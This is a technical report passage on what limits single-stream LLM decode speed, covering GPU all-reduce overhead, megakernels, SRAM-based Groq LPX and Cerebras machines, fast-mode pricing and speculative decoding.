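In LIMINAL, serving one user at top speed uses at most 1% of the hardware's arithmetic capacity. Adding users raises total output per watt and, at short contexts, barely slows each user's output.

For Llama 3 70B on 128 chips with contexts of 4,000 tokens, lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second increases output per watt nearly thirtyfold. Davies and colleagues put the slowdown at about 10%, though it is closer to 7%. The numbers correspond to a batch of 32. The chips can read the 31 additional caches, about 21 GB in total, in 0.04 ms, and the weights and the number of collectives stay the same.

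This figure is somewhat too favourable, because in LIMINAL a collective takes no longer for 32 users than for one. At 16 bits per number, 32 vectors take up 524 KB, and sending them over a Blackwell GPU's NVLink takes about 0.6 microseconds, even if the switch does the adding. That adds 0.14 ms over 240 collectives. Each user would get about 1,500 tokens per second instead of 1,913, and the total output would still be about 23 times that of a single user.

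The gain from batching shrinks with long contexts. At 128,000 tokens, each user's cache takes up about 21 GB at 8 bits per number, and reading 32 of them takes 1.3 ms. Each user's speed would fall from 1,900 to about 540 tokens per second, so the batch would produce only about nine times the output of one user alone. Sankaralingam's talk gives a lower general figure of a five- to sevenfold gain in efficiency, with a stream running 5 to 10% slower.

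In the study's comparison of memory types, designs that use only SRAM, or connect it across a whole wafer, reach high speeds. For Llama 3 70B at short contexts, the wafer design is 1.6 times as fast as chips with HBM3e. But when users accept lower speeds, both SRAM designs produce only about a tenth as much output per watt as the designs with DRAM, because they have too little memory to hold many users' caches. The power estimates include the chips, their memory and the host servers, but not the energy used for communication between chips.

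## What do measurements on GPU servers show?

Eight H200 GPUs run Llama 3.1 8B less than twice as fast as one. With 8-bit weights and one request at a time, Taneja and colleagues measured 2.73 ms per token (about 370 tokens per second) on one GPU and 1.43 ms (about 700 tokens per second) on eight. Their software was already faster than what most operators use, and vLLM took 1.3 times as long per token on the same eight GPUs.

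To measure how much of the 1.43 ms goes to all-reduces, Taneja and colleagues ran the model without them. Each GPU passed its own partial result straight to the next operation, which makes the output useless but leaves the other work unchanged. The model ran 43% faster on eight GPUs and 18% faster on two. All-reduces therefore take 30% of the time on eight GPUs, or 0.43 ms per token.

Perfect scaling would have cut the single-GPU time to an eighth, or 0.34 ms. Adding the all-reduce time brings the total to 0.77 ms, which leaves 0.66 ms of the measured time unexplained.

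Much of this overhead exists even on one GPU. An H200 reads memory at 4.8 TB/s, so it needs about 1.7 ms for the model's 8 GB of weights, but a token takes 1 ms longer than that. Suppose that the time without all-reduces has one part that shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs and another that stays fixed. The measurements then give

one GPU: 1.98 ms + 0.75 ms = 2.73 ms

eight GPUs: 0.25 ms + 0.75 ms = 1.00 ms

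Two measurements are too few to test this assumption. If it is roughly right, no number of H200s would run this model faster than about 1,330 tokens per second with this software, even if all-reduces took no time.

All-reduces matter less for Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion weights per token. Leaving them out raised its speed by 16% on four GPUs and 21% on eight.

### Overhead without communication

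When a layer of Llama 3.1 8B is split over eight GPUs, each GPU reads about 27 MB of weights, which takes less than 6 microseconds. Several multiplications share that time, and the shortest reads its weights in under half a microsecond. Before each multiplication, the GPU must start a program, request the first weights and wait for them to arrive. These steps take about as long on eight GPUs as on one, and the memory runs below full speed during them.

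Tests on a single GPU show similar overhead. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, timed Llama 2 7B on an H100. Each token took 9.6 ms, although the GPU could have read the weights in 3.7 ms. Each token required well over a thousand kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. A compiler that merged many of them cut the time per token to 5.7 ms.

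When overhead takes up most of the time per token, adding GPUs barely speeds up the model. *SPEAR* (2026), a system for serving models with 4-bit weights, took 6.0 to 6.3 ms per token for Llama 2 13B on two, three and four GH200s, which combine an H100-class GPU with a host processor. Two of these GPUs can read the weights in less than 1 ms, so reading them faster could save less than 1 ms per token.

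### Running the whole model as one kernel

Replaying recorded launches reduces the host processor's work, but each kernel normally still starts only after the previous one has finished on the whole GPU. A megakernel avoids this delay by merging the whole pass through the model into a single kernel, which can load the next operation's weights while the current one is running. The 2.73 and 1.43 ms times come from a megakernel, so the unexplained 0.66 ms remains even with this improvement.

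*Understanding GPU Megakernels* (Qiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.2 1B running on one H100 as a megakernel and as 80 separate kernels, five per layer, with the same code for each operation. Even with recorded launches, the GPU was idle for about 1 microsecond between kernels, which adds up to 50 to 100 microseconds per token. The separate kernels took 98 microseconds longer than the megakernel, on a total of roughly 1.07 ms.

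They then turned on an NVIDIA feature called programmatic dependent launch, which lets a kernel start, set itself up and load weights while the previous one is finishing. The new kernel waits only when it needs the previous kernel's result. With this feature, the 80 kernels were 5.7% faster than the megakernel. Starting early was enough to match the megakernel's speed, and loading weights early saved another 61.5 microseconds.

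The megakernel was slower than the separate kernels because its parts have to signal one another when results are ready. A GPU must make a result visible to all its cores before signaling that it is ready, and this takes longer when many memory reads are under way. In a separate test, the median time for one signal rose from 2.8 to 17.2 microseconds as Qiang and colleagues tripled the data being read. Loading weights early therefore slows the signals. The original megakernel skipped the visibility step and was faster than the separate kernels, but it risked reading outdated values.

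Each method removes most of the gaps between kernels but leaves some overhead. Reading the weights of Llama 3.2 1B takes an H100 about 0.74 ms, so even the fastest correct version spent roughly 0.27 ms on other things. That is 17 microseconds for each of the model's 16 layers, with no communication between GPUs. The fixed 0.75 ms estimated for Llama 3.1 8B comes to 23 microseconds for each of its 32 layers.

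### Removing the waits around an all-reduce

On eight H200s, the faster of vLLM's two all-reduce programs takes 5.11 microseconds for 8 KB. Taneja and colleagues found that barriers account for 3.15 microseconds of that time. Their design, SiFAR, removes the barriers in three steps.

Alternating between two buffers, as in Shen and colleagues' program, makes the barrier at the end unnecessary. Serving software rarely does this, because a general communication library has no information about when the model will reuse a buffer, and PyTorch reuses free memory as soon as it can. Taneja and colleagues solved this by giving each all-reduce the previous buffer as an extra, unused input, so that PyTorch keeps that buffer intact until the all-reduce has run.

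Two buffers are enough only for the one-shot method. The two-shot method also needs the final barrier to ensure that the second round's data has arrived. But on eight GPUs, one-shot takes 4.01 microseconds to move the data, compared with 1.96 for two-shot, because each GPU fetches seven vectors. SiFAR therefore has the switch add up the whole vector for each GPU. Repeating the addition takes almost no extra time when the vectors are small.

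SiFAR avoids the barrier at the start by fetching the sum early and checking it afterwards. Each GPU sets a flag when its partial result is ready, and the receiver adds up the flags it reads. If the total is too low, the receiver fetches the sum again.

The gains for Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs were:

| Change | Added speed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full sum from the switch | 6.7 |
| Two alternating buffers | 3.4 |
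| Fetching before confirmation | 8.5 |
| Total | 18.6 |

The time per token fell from 1.43 to about 1.21 ms, or 830 tokens per second, which recovered about half of the time spent on all-reduces. Removing the barriers without any checks would have raised the gain only to 21.6%, so most of the remaining all-reduce time is the transfer itself. The gain shrank to 14.6% with contexts of 16,000 tokens and to 10.2% with four requests at once, because other work took up more of the time. It was 9.1% on two GPUs, and 13.1% for Qwen3.5-397B on eight.

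The early fetch is safe only if a GPU that is ahead of another stays ahead. Otherwise, the faster GPU could read an unfinished result, stall, and then read the flag after the slower GPU had caught up, so the check would pass even though the data was wrong. Taneja and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because GPUs normally run a kernel to completion without interruption. SiFAR's output matched that of a standard all-reduce over 100,000 decode steps, which is good evidence that the early fetch is safe on an ordinary server, but not a guarantee.

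### A smaller gain under heavier load

*flash-comm* (November 2026) removes barriers in the same two ways as Shen and colleagues' program, by sending flags with the data or by filling a buffer beforehand. It chooses between these methods, and between one round and two, using a table of times measured for each GPU type, group size and message size.

The program also fixes the order in which GPUs add the vectors. Computers round after every addition, so a different order can change the last digits of the sum. If each GPU added vectors as they arrived, two GPUs could get slightly different results and send a token to different experts.

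On eight B300s running DeepSeek V4 Flash, *flash-comm* cut the time per token by 1.7 to 6.8% compared with the best existing program, at loads of 16 to 512 simultaneous requests. The time fell from 2.99 to 2.94 ms at 16 requests and from 4.38 to 4.08 ms at 32, the largest relative gain. In a profile of one workload, all-reduces took 1.68 of 14.73 ms, so making them instant would have saved at most 11.4%.

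These results provide little evidence about a single stream. The tests started at 16 requests, and *flash-comm* was no faster than the existing program at the message sizes that one request typically produces.

### Link latency across GPU generations

*flash-comm* measured three types of GPU and found that a newer chip can take longer to synchronise. All the measurements used recorded launches on servers with eight GPUs. The barrier times exclude the time of an empty kernel, so they cover only the communication between GPUs. The all-reduce is *flash-comm*'s own and has no barriers, so it can finish sooner than a barrier.

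Aimuyo, Gandhi and Kozyrakis (2026) describe another communication program, *Purlin*, and measure the round-trip time over NVLink. The table combines both sets of measurements with the links' rated bandwidth.

| GPU | NVLink bandwidth, each direction | Round trip | Barrier | 1 KB all-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 300 GB/s | 2.20 µs | | |
| H100 | 450 GB/s | | 2.66 µs | 2.54 µs |
| H200 | 450 GB/s | 2.13 µs | 1.87 µs | 2.46 µs |
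| B200 | 900 GB/s | 2.80 µs | | |
| B300 | 900 GB/s | | 4.33 µs | 3.33 µs |

The B300 has twice the link bandwidth of the H200, but its barrier takes 2.3 times as long and its all-reduce 1.35 times as long. Aimuyo and colleagues independently found the same tendency between the A100 and the B200, with bandwidth tripling while round-trip time rose 27%.

Part of the reason may be that a Blackwell GPU is made of two pieces of silicon. According to *flash-comm*, reaching the far side of the cache takes 94 nanoseconds longer than reaching the near side on a B300, and 44 nanoseconds longer on an H200. The extra 50 nanoseconds is far too little to explain the whole increase unless an all-reduce crosses the chip many times.

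Blackwell's disadvantage depends heavily on the software. Shen and colleagues measured barriers of just over 1 microsecond on GB200s, which also use Blackwell GPUs, though their barrier gave weaker guarantees about when data becomes visible. Their all-reduce between two GB200s took 1.5 microseconds, faster than any in the table, but it involved fewer GPUs and a smaller message. So the evidence that latency has not improved is fairly strong, but the 4.33-microsecond barrier is a poor guide to what a Blackwell GPU can do.

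### Communication's share of decode time

Several groups measured this share in 2026, all on servers with eight GPUs:

| Measured by | GPUs | Model and load | Share of decode time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taneja and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request | 30% |
| Taneja and colleagues | H200 | Qwen3.5-397B, one request | 17% |
| Jiang and colleagues | H200 | Llama 2 and Mixtral models, few requests | up to 19% |
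| Mirzaei and Mitra | A100 | Qwen2.5-32B, 64 requests | 30–40% |

Aimuyo and colleagues found a similar 30 to 32% for complete requests, including prefill, with Qwen3.5-122B on eight A100s. Replacing the standard communication software, mostly NCCL, made those requests up to 1.25 times as fast.

Communication's share can be low either because communication is fast or because everything else is slow. Jiang and colleagues used NVIDIA's standard serving software, TensorRT-LLM, with all-reduces that already added up the vectors in the switch. Taneja and colleagues measured a share of 30% with a megakernel, which Jiang and colleagues cite as a sign that communication will matter more as other overheads disappear.

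Mirzaei and Mitra varied the batch size and the number of GPUs. At small batch sizes, communication time hardly changed as the batch grew, because most of it was the fixed time that each all-reduce takes. At large ones, it grew almost in proportion to the batch. Even then, decode used only about 150 GB/s of the links' rated 600 GB/s (counting both directions), while prefill reached 250 GB/s.

Larger groups of GPUs spent more time on communication and less on matrix multiplication. Multiplication time fell by more than communication time rose, so the time per token kept falling up to eight GPUs. Eight A100s had therefore not reached the point where adding another GPU slows the model down, at least for a 32-billion-weight model with 16-bit weights.

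In Taneja and colleagues' tests, processing four requests at once instead of one raised the time per token by 45%. All-reduces took up a smaller share of that time, because the time spent on attention and matrix multiplications grew more. Adding a few requests to a single one can therefore lower the all-reduce share, which can rise again once there is enough data to slow the all-reduces.

### Beyond eight GPUs

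A rack such as the GB200 NVL72 would allow the most direct test of the theoretical limits, because its 72 GPUs can exchange data entirely over NVLink. Shen and colleagues timed all-reduces on up to 64 of these GPUs, but they ran complete models on only four and eight. With eight requests and contexts of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, their all-reduces cut the time per token by 7 to 13% on four GPUs and 9 to 11% on eight.

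For Llama 3.1 70B on four GPUs, each microsecond saved per all-reduce cut the time per token by about 0.9%. In the ideal case of eight H100s that only read weights and communicate, the same saving would cut it by about 6%. The real system gained less because each token took much longer for other reasons, including the long contexts.

*GC-MoE K3* (2026) tested decoding on 8, 16 and 32 GB200 GPUs. On 32 GPUs with two tokens each, its software took 128 microseconds, compared with 157 for the serving program SGLang. These tests used expert parallelism with work for every GPU, so they don't show how fast a single request could run.

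No one seems to have published measurements of a single stream running with tensor parallelism on more than eight GPUs in one NVLink domain. The speeds of around 2,000 tokens per second that Davies and colleagues calculated for Llama 3 70B on 128 chips therefore remain untested.

One possible obstacle at that scale is GPUs drifting out of step. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, recorded about 300,000 collectives during training on four and eight GPUs. Although the GPUs had equal work, they reached the same collective hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. Most of the difference came from matrix multiplications that ran slightly faster on one GPU than on another. Devraj and colleagues estimate that the wait grows at least logarithmically with group size, since every GPU waits for the slowest one.

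Drift should slow decode far less, because the GPUs have so little time to get out of step. A 1% variation is 10 microseconds in a multiplication that takes a millisecond, but only 0.1 microseconds in one that takes 10 microseconds. Taneja and colleagues saw almost no drift after a token's first all-reduce. Still, about a third of SiFAR's early fetches on eight GPUs came too soon, so the GPUs were not perfectly in step. With 64 GPUs, there would be more chances for one to be late.

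The fixed overhead in each layer looks like a bigger obstacle. If Llama 3 70B had the same 23 microseconds per layer as the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, its 80 layers would add about 1.9 ms per token. That alone would limit a stream to roughly 530 tokens per second, however many GPUs shared the weights. The estimate is rough, but SemiAnalysis' test of GLM-5 is consistent with a large overhead. Even with TileRT, which also runs decode as a single program, eight B200s took 2.0 ms per token, about 1.3 ms longer than reading the weights at full speed would take.

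## How do SRAM-based machines reach thousands of tokens per second?

In August 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a dense model, at a context of 100,000 tokens. The model ran on NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 small chips that keep their weights in SRAM. NVIDIA says this was the machine's first test by an outside party. Each token took 0.29 ms, enough time for a GPU server to get through about 12 layers at the 23 microseconds of fixed overhead per layer estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on H200s.

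Reading weights from SRAM takes almost no time, but so little SRAM fits on a chip that a large model needs dozens or hundreds of chips. These chips have to exchange results very quickly. Groq solved this by planning every exchange in advance. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its staff in December 2025. Cerebras builds chips the size of a silicon wafer, so most exchanges stay on the chip.

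### Fitting a model into SRAM

Each Groq 3 chip, which NVIDIA calls a language processing unit (LPU), has about 0.5 GB of SRAM, so a rack of 256 has 128 GB. The weights alone set a minimum number of chips:

- Gemma 4 31B at 8 bits: 31 GB ÷ 0.5 GB = 62 chips
- a model with a trillion weights at 4 bits: 500 GB ÷ 0.5 GB = 1,000 chips, or about four racks

KV caches need space too. For Llama 3 70B, the 42.9 GB cache of a single request with 128,000 tokens would fill 86 LPUs.

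A Cerebras wafer has 44 GB of SRAM. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, calculates how many wafers it takes to hold Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.5 TB, or 16 GB for each of the 93 layers. Ordinary attention is used in 24 layers, and each of these gets its own wafer, which leaves 28 GB for KV caches. The other 69 use linear attention, which stores a small, fixed-size state for each request instead of keys and values for every token, so two of these layers fit on one wafer. The model therefore needs 24 + 35 = 59 wafers.

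### Why pipelining pays here

A pipeline doesn't speed up a single token on GPUs, but on Cerebras machines and LPUs it lets all the weights stay in fast memory. Cerebras runs its models as pipelines, and NVIDIA lists splitting by layer as a way to spread large models over LPUs.

An LPU reads its entire SRAM in 3.3 microseconds (500 MB at 150 TB/s), while an H100 needs 24 ms to read its 80 GB of HBM. If 62 LPUs processed Gemma's layers one after another, with 61 idle at any moment, their reads would total only 0.21 ms per token, compared with 9.4 ms for the same weights on an H100. A single LPU working alone would have to fetch most of the weights over its links, which would take 25 ms at about 1.25 TB/s in each direction.

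The gap between memory bandwidth and link bandwidth is even larger for a wafer. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, gives the bandwidth of its SRAM as 21 PB/s and that of its external links as 150 GB/s. Cerebras splits Llama 3 70B over four wafers. At 16 bits, streaming the weights over one wafer's links would take almost a second per token. With the weights already in SRAM, only the token's 16 KB vector has to cross from wafer to wafer. Chieng puts each crossing at roughly 2 microseconds, so four take about 8 microseconds per token.

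Tensor parallelism between wafers would slow this stream down, because its 160 all-reduces per token would take at least 0.32 ms at 2 microseconds each. It also wouldn't speed up SRAM reads. Cerebras assigns each layer to a region of a wafer, where the cores read their own SRAM. Splitting the layer over four wafers would give it four smaller regions with the same total bandwidth as the original one.

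Xie and colleagues say the links' low bandwidth rules out this kind of splitting, which is true when the machine serves many users. For a single request, the links' latency matters more than their bandwidth, because sending 16 KB at 150 GB/s takes only 0.11 microseconds.

### Messages on a timetable

With standard software, barriers take up more than half the time of a small all-reduce on eight H200s. The LPX avoids these barriers. Before the model runs, NVIDIA's compiler sets the clock cycle in which each chip will compute each result and the link that will carry it. An LPU sends each result in the cycle it becomes ready, and the receiving LPU uses it in the cycle it arrives. The LPUs don't have to exchange requests or flags, because the schedule guarantees that the data is there.

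This requires chips whose timing the compiler can predict exactly. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report from the Hot Chips conference, LPUs have no branches, the instructions that let a program take different paths. They also have no hardware-managed caches, so the time to read a number doesn't depend on what the chip read before. Their clocks still run at slightly different rates, so the links compensate for the drift and software realigns the chips from time to time.

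Each LPU has 96 direct links to other LPUs and can forward messages between chips that aren't directly connected. Because the compiler plans all the traffic, it never puts two messages on the same link at once. The hardware therefore doesn't need flow control, the mechanism that makes a sender wait when a receiver is full.

The timetable also lets LPUs overlap communication with computation for a single token, which GPUs can hardly do. LPUs compute and send data in vectors of 320 bytes, so a chip can send 320 columns of an output as soon as they are finished, while it works on the next ones. One link moves a vector in about 23 nanoseconds.

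A fixed schedule suits a dense model like Gemma best. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router selects experts for each token at run time, after the compiler has set the schedule. ServeTheHome mentions that NVIDIA has to fit changing workloads into static schedules, but gives no details of how well this works. The published LPX measurements are all for Gemma.

### One wafer instead of many chips

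Chip makers normally print many copies of a chip on a wafer and cut them apart. The printing equipment can expose at most 858 mm² at a time, which limits the size of each chip. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and runs wires across the gaps where the cuts would go. The result is a single chip of 46,225 mm², made up of 84 identical blocks with 900,000 working cores in total.

When the cores combine partial results within a layer, the data travels over ordinary on-chip wires, so it avoids the link circuits that accounted for most of the transfer time in the prototype by Jiang and colleagues.

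The same construction explains the wafer's slow external links. All 84 blocks need the same pattern so that their wires meet at the edges. If Cerebras added more link circuits to the pattern, they would appear in every block, even in the middle of the wafer, where they couldn't reach the outside. They would also take up space that the cores and SRAM need.

Larger models will keep needing more wafers, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras's second-generation wafer had 40 GB of SRAM, and the third has 44 GB despite a newer manufacturing process. The three wafers in its CS-4 system, introduced in August 2026, still hold 44 GB each, although Cerebras says each is up to twice as fast as before.

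Both companies hope to gain capacity by stacking silicon. NVIDIA plans to stack extra SRAM on a later LPU, the LP40. Cerebras is exploring bonding a wafer of DRAM, and another with optical links, to its processor wafer. Xie and colleagues doubt that the bonded wafers will be ready soon, because it is hard to bond whole wafers that run this hot.

### How to read the 3,431 tokens per second

NVIDIA ran the test machine in its own data centre, and Artificial Analysis took the measurements. The machine generated 3,382 tokens per second with a context of 10,000 tokens, slightly fewer than with 100,000, so the longer KV cache caused almost no slowdown. NVIDIA credits this to splitting the work finely across the rack, and expects similar speeds with several hundred thousand tokens of context.

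StorageReview reports that the LPX ran this model about four times as fast as the nearest platform in Artificial Analysis' chart. ServeTheHome thinks that platform is Cerebras's CS-3. But the competitors were public services, which may share their hardware among many customers, so the chart doesn't show that the chips themselves differ by a factor of four.

NVIDIA doesn't say whether the test used speculative decoding, but another of its results suggests it did. On a set of coding problems, NVIDIA measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second with the same model on the LPX, and more than 5,500 on a fifth of the problems. A machine that follows a fixed timetable and generates one token per pass should take about the same time for every token, whatever the text. With speculative decoding, it generates predictable text such as code faster because more guesses are right. Differences in how the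 two tests counted tokens could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

If the LPX did generate several tokens per pass, each pass took longer than 0.29 ms, and the result can't be compared directly with the limits that Davies and colleagues calculated for one token per pass. At 8 bits, the weights alone need at least 62 LPUs, so the result still shows that dozens of chips can work on a single stream at thousands of tokens per second.

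OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs a much more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras hardware. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a speed of up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which would make the standard speed about 54 tokens per second. Neither company says whether the service uses speculative decoding or what context length the figure applies to.

Complete tasks speed up less than token generation does. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that in Cerebras's own test on GDP-Val, a set of office tasks, the model finished 5.6 times as fast as in standard mode. If generation was 14 times as fast throughout, it had taken up about 88% of the original time. The remaining work, which would include reading prompts and running tools, would have grown from about 12% of the total time to nearly two thirds.

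### Speed falls as models grow

The clearest comparison is from April 2024, when Groq ran two sizes of Llama 3 on its earlier chips. Artificial Analysis measured 877 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model and 284 for the 70-billion. The larger model has almost nine times as many weights and was 3.1 times slower. Erdil's square-root rule predicts a factor of 3.0, but he derived it for GPUs, so the close match may be luck.

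Speeds on Cerebras machines have also been lower for larger models. The table adds figures from TechIntelPro, Willison (2025) and Cerebras to OpenAI's.

| Model | Weights | Tokens per second | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 3,000 | Cerebras and the cloud company Core42, 2025 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 2,000 | Cerebras, August 2025 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 981 | Artificial Analysis, May 2026 |
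| GPT-5.6 Sol | not disclosed | up to 750 | OpenAI, August 2026 |

These figures come from different dates and software versions, and only one is from an independent tester, so they indicate the direction more reliably than the exact rate. VentureBeat reported that Kimi K2.6 was the first trillion-parameter open model Cerebras served in production.

In a strict pipeline of SRAM chips, doubling a dense model's weights doubles both the number of chips in line and the time per token. Splitting each layer over more chips recovers some of this time, and mixture-of-experts models avoid some of it because each token uses only a few experts. Data must still cross between chips, and Xie and colleagues point out that the delay from these crossings grows in proportion to the number of wafers.

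With Kimi K3 on 59 wafers, the crossings between wafers take about 0.12 ms per token, which alone would limit the stream to roughly 8,500 tokens per second. Chieng gives 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models with several trillion weights on the newer wafers, or about 0.5 to 1 ms per token. Most of that time would go to work inside the wafers, at about 4 to 9 microseconds per layer if each pass produces one token.

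NVIDIA's projections are consistent with this. For a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion weights and a context of 400,000 tokens, NVIDIA projects that Rubin GPUs and LPUs together will serve each user at around 400 tokens per second or more. That setting is meant to serve many users economically rather than to reach the highest possible speed.

### Leaving attention to the GPUs

NVIDIA mostly sells the LPX as an addition to its GPU racks. In one arrangement, the GPUs store the KV cache and compute attention for every layer, while the LPUs run each layer's feed-forward block, including any experts. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has about 20.7 TB of HBM, 160 times the SRAM in an LPX rack, so it can hold caches for far more users.

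The token's vector has to travel from the GPUs to the LPUs and back once for every layer with full attention. A programmable chip called an FPGA connects the two sides, because the LPUs follow a timetable and the GPUs don't. NVIDIA gives no figure for the delay. Assuming 2 microseconds each way, as between Cerebras wafers, the cost per token would be

Llama 3 70B, 80 layers with full attention: 160 × 2 µs = 0.32 ms

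Kimi K3, 24 layers with full attention: 48 × 2 µs ≈ 0.10 ms

For Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens of context, eight Rubin GPUs would need another 0.28 ms to read the KV cache. This would keep the stream below about 1,700 tokens per second, even if the LPUs' computation took no time. If transfers between the GPUs and LPUs took 5 microseconds each way, the limit would drop to about 930 tokens per second. Models that use full attention in only some of their layers suit this arrangement much better.

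NVIDIA keeps the GPUs and LPUs busy despite the delay by dividing the users into small groups. While the GPUs compute attention for one group, the LPUs process another. Each token still has to wait for its own transfers between them.

Another option is to use GPUs only to process the prompt. They send the prompt's KV cache to the SRAM machine once, and all decoding happens there. NVIDIA also supports this. Its explanation of the Gemma result refers to SRAM across the rack, which suggests that the LPUs held the cache in that test.

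Cerebras put the same division into production in November 2026, with AMD GPUs processing the prompts. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports five times as much output per megawatt for gpt-oss-120b, with no loss of speed. A gain that large implies that prompts had been using at least four fifths of the wafers' capacity. Talpade also argues that this division allows higher speeds than separating attention from the feed-forward blocks. Cerebras has an interest in that conclusion, but the time the crossings take supports it for models with many full-attention layers.

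In a third arrangement, LPUs run a small model that drafts tokens, and GPUs check them with the large model. Only the draft tokens and the results of the checks have to move between the racks.

### What fast tokens cost

When Anthropic introduced its fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, customers paid six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. By May 2026, Xie and colleagues found that fast mode was only about 1.75 times as fast, at roughly 70 tokens per second compared with 40 in standard mode. Their company still spent 80% of its AI budget on fast mode in April.

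The premium has since fallen. Fast mode for both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra costs twice the standard price. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's standard price is $50 per million output tokens, so fast mode costs $100. OpenAI promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Fast mode for API Customers*.

OpenAI announced no price for the Cerebras version of Ultrafast, which it initially offered only to selected customers. In October 2026, it released an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs instead. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) puts the speed of this mode at up to eight times that of standard mode but gives no figure in tokens per second. OpenAI evidently doesn't need SRAM machines for every very fast service. Its head of inference, Philippe Tillet, says Astra can itself write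 fast GPU programs, and GPU servers have been losing much of their time to software.

For small models, high speed can be cheap. In 2025, Cerebras charged $0.69 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b at 3,000 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Groq* lists gpt-oss-20b on Groq's own cloud at 891 tokens per second in August 2026, at an average price of $0.10 per million input and output tokens.

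Large models are more expensive to run this way because the operator has to buy enough SRAM for all the weights before serving anyone. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one single-wafer CS-3 machine cost $450,000. For DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights, they compare 24 of these machines with five racks of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs that cost about the same. The wafers have about 1 TB of SRAM in total, and the GPU racks have 100 TB of HBM, most of which is free for users' caches.

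The LPX has the same weakness. ServeTheHome reports that a whole rack produces 11,000 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, enough for only about three streams at the speed Artificial Analysis measured. NVIDIA's own curves show that moving more work from GPUs to LPUs makes each stream up to five times as fast but lowers total output for the same power. Davies and colleagues found a similar loss of output in the SRAM designs they modelled.

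## Can changes to the model or the decoding method raise the limit?

Better links and software shorten each all-reduce. Changes to the model can remove some of the all-reduces altogether, and changes to the decoding method can get several tokens out of one pass. Under tensor parallelism, the time per token is roughly

(layers × collectives per layer × time per collective + memory time) ÷ tokens per pass

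More tokens per pass help most because they shrink both terms. They also spread out launch delays and other overheads that the formula leaves out.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

A model can process several tokens together if they all exist already, which is why prefill is fast. Speculative decoding uses the same property during decode. A cheap drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. A round has four steps:

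1. The drafter generates g tokens and records the probability q that it gave each one.
2. The large model processes all g tokens in a single pass, which gives its own probability p for each.
3. From left to right, the program accepts each guess with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, the program discards that guess and all later ones, which built on a wrong token. It then draws a replacement at random, giving each token in the vocabulary a weight of max(0, p − q).

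The output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated every token itself. Suppose the drafter gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, while the large model gives each 50%. The drafter proposes "cat" 70% of the time, and the program accepts it with probability 5/7, so "cat" comes out 50% of the time. The program always accepts "dog", which the drafter proposes 30% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program rejects "cat" and always replaces it with "dog", the only word to which the large model gives a higher probability than the drafter does. This brings the total for "dog" to 50%.

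Checking five guesses with Llama 3 70B takes one read of the weights and 160 all-reduces, the same as generating one token. If each guess has the same chance a of acceptance, independently of the others, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per round as

(1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 5, the average is (1 − 0.33) ÷ 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 between larger and smaller Llama models. *Beneath the Tokens* (Sah, 2026) uses g + 1 as the exponent because the large model's pass yields one extra token when all the guesses are right. This raises the average to 3.7.

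Longer drafts soon stop helping. With a = 0.8, even an endless draft would give only five tokens per round. Drafting also takes time. If each drafter pass takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, then by Erdil's formula the speedup peaks at 2.3 with seven guesses and falls to 1.9 with 16.

Splitting the model across chips makes a conventional drafter slower relative to the main model. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many weights as Llama 3 70B, but it has 32 layers to the larger model's 80, and every layer needs all-reduces. The top speeds from Erdil's simple formula imply that a pass of the 8B model takes about a quarter as long as a pass of the 70B model. At that ratio, the speedup from speculative decoding peaks at about 1.5. At equal cost per token, Erdil's complete model gives a speedup of 66% for Llama 3 70B and a factor of two for Llama 3.1 405B. However, the settings he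 lists for the 70B model show a smaller rise, from 69 to 95 tokens per second.

In mixture-of-experts models, checking several guessed tokens at once means reading more experts, because different tokens use different experts. If DeepSeek-V3 routed tokens at random, checking five at once would mean reading about 38 experts per layer instead of 8. Speculative decoding would then save little of the time spent reading experts, but it would still reduce the number of all-reduces.

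### Drafters with only a few layers

Newer drafters have one to five layers and take the large model's internal vectors as input, so they don't have to process the text from scratch. DeepSeek-V3 came with a drafter for multi-token prediction (MTP), which DeepSeek trained together with the rest of the model. In tests by vLLM's developers, drafting one extra token per pass nearly doubled the speed of DeepSeek V3.2.

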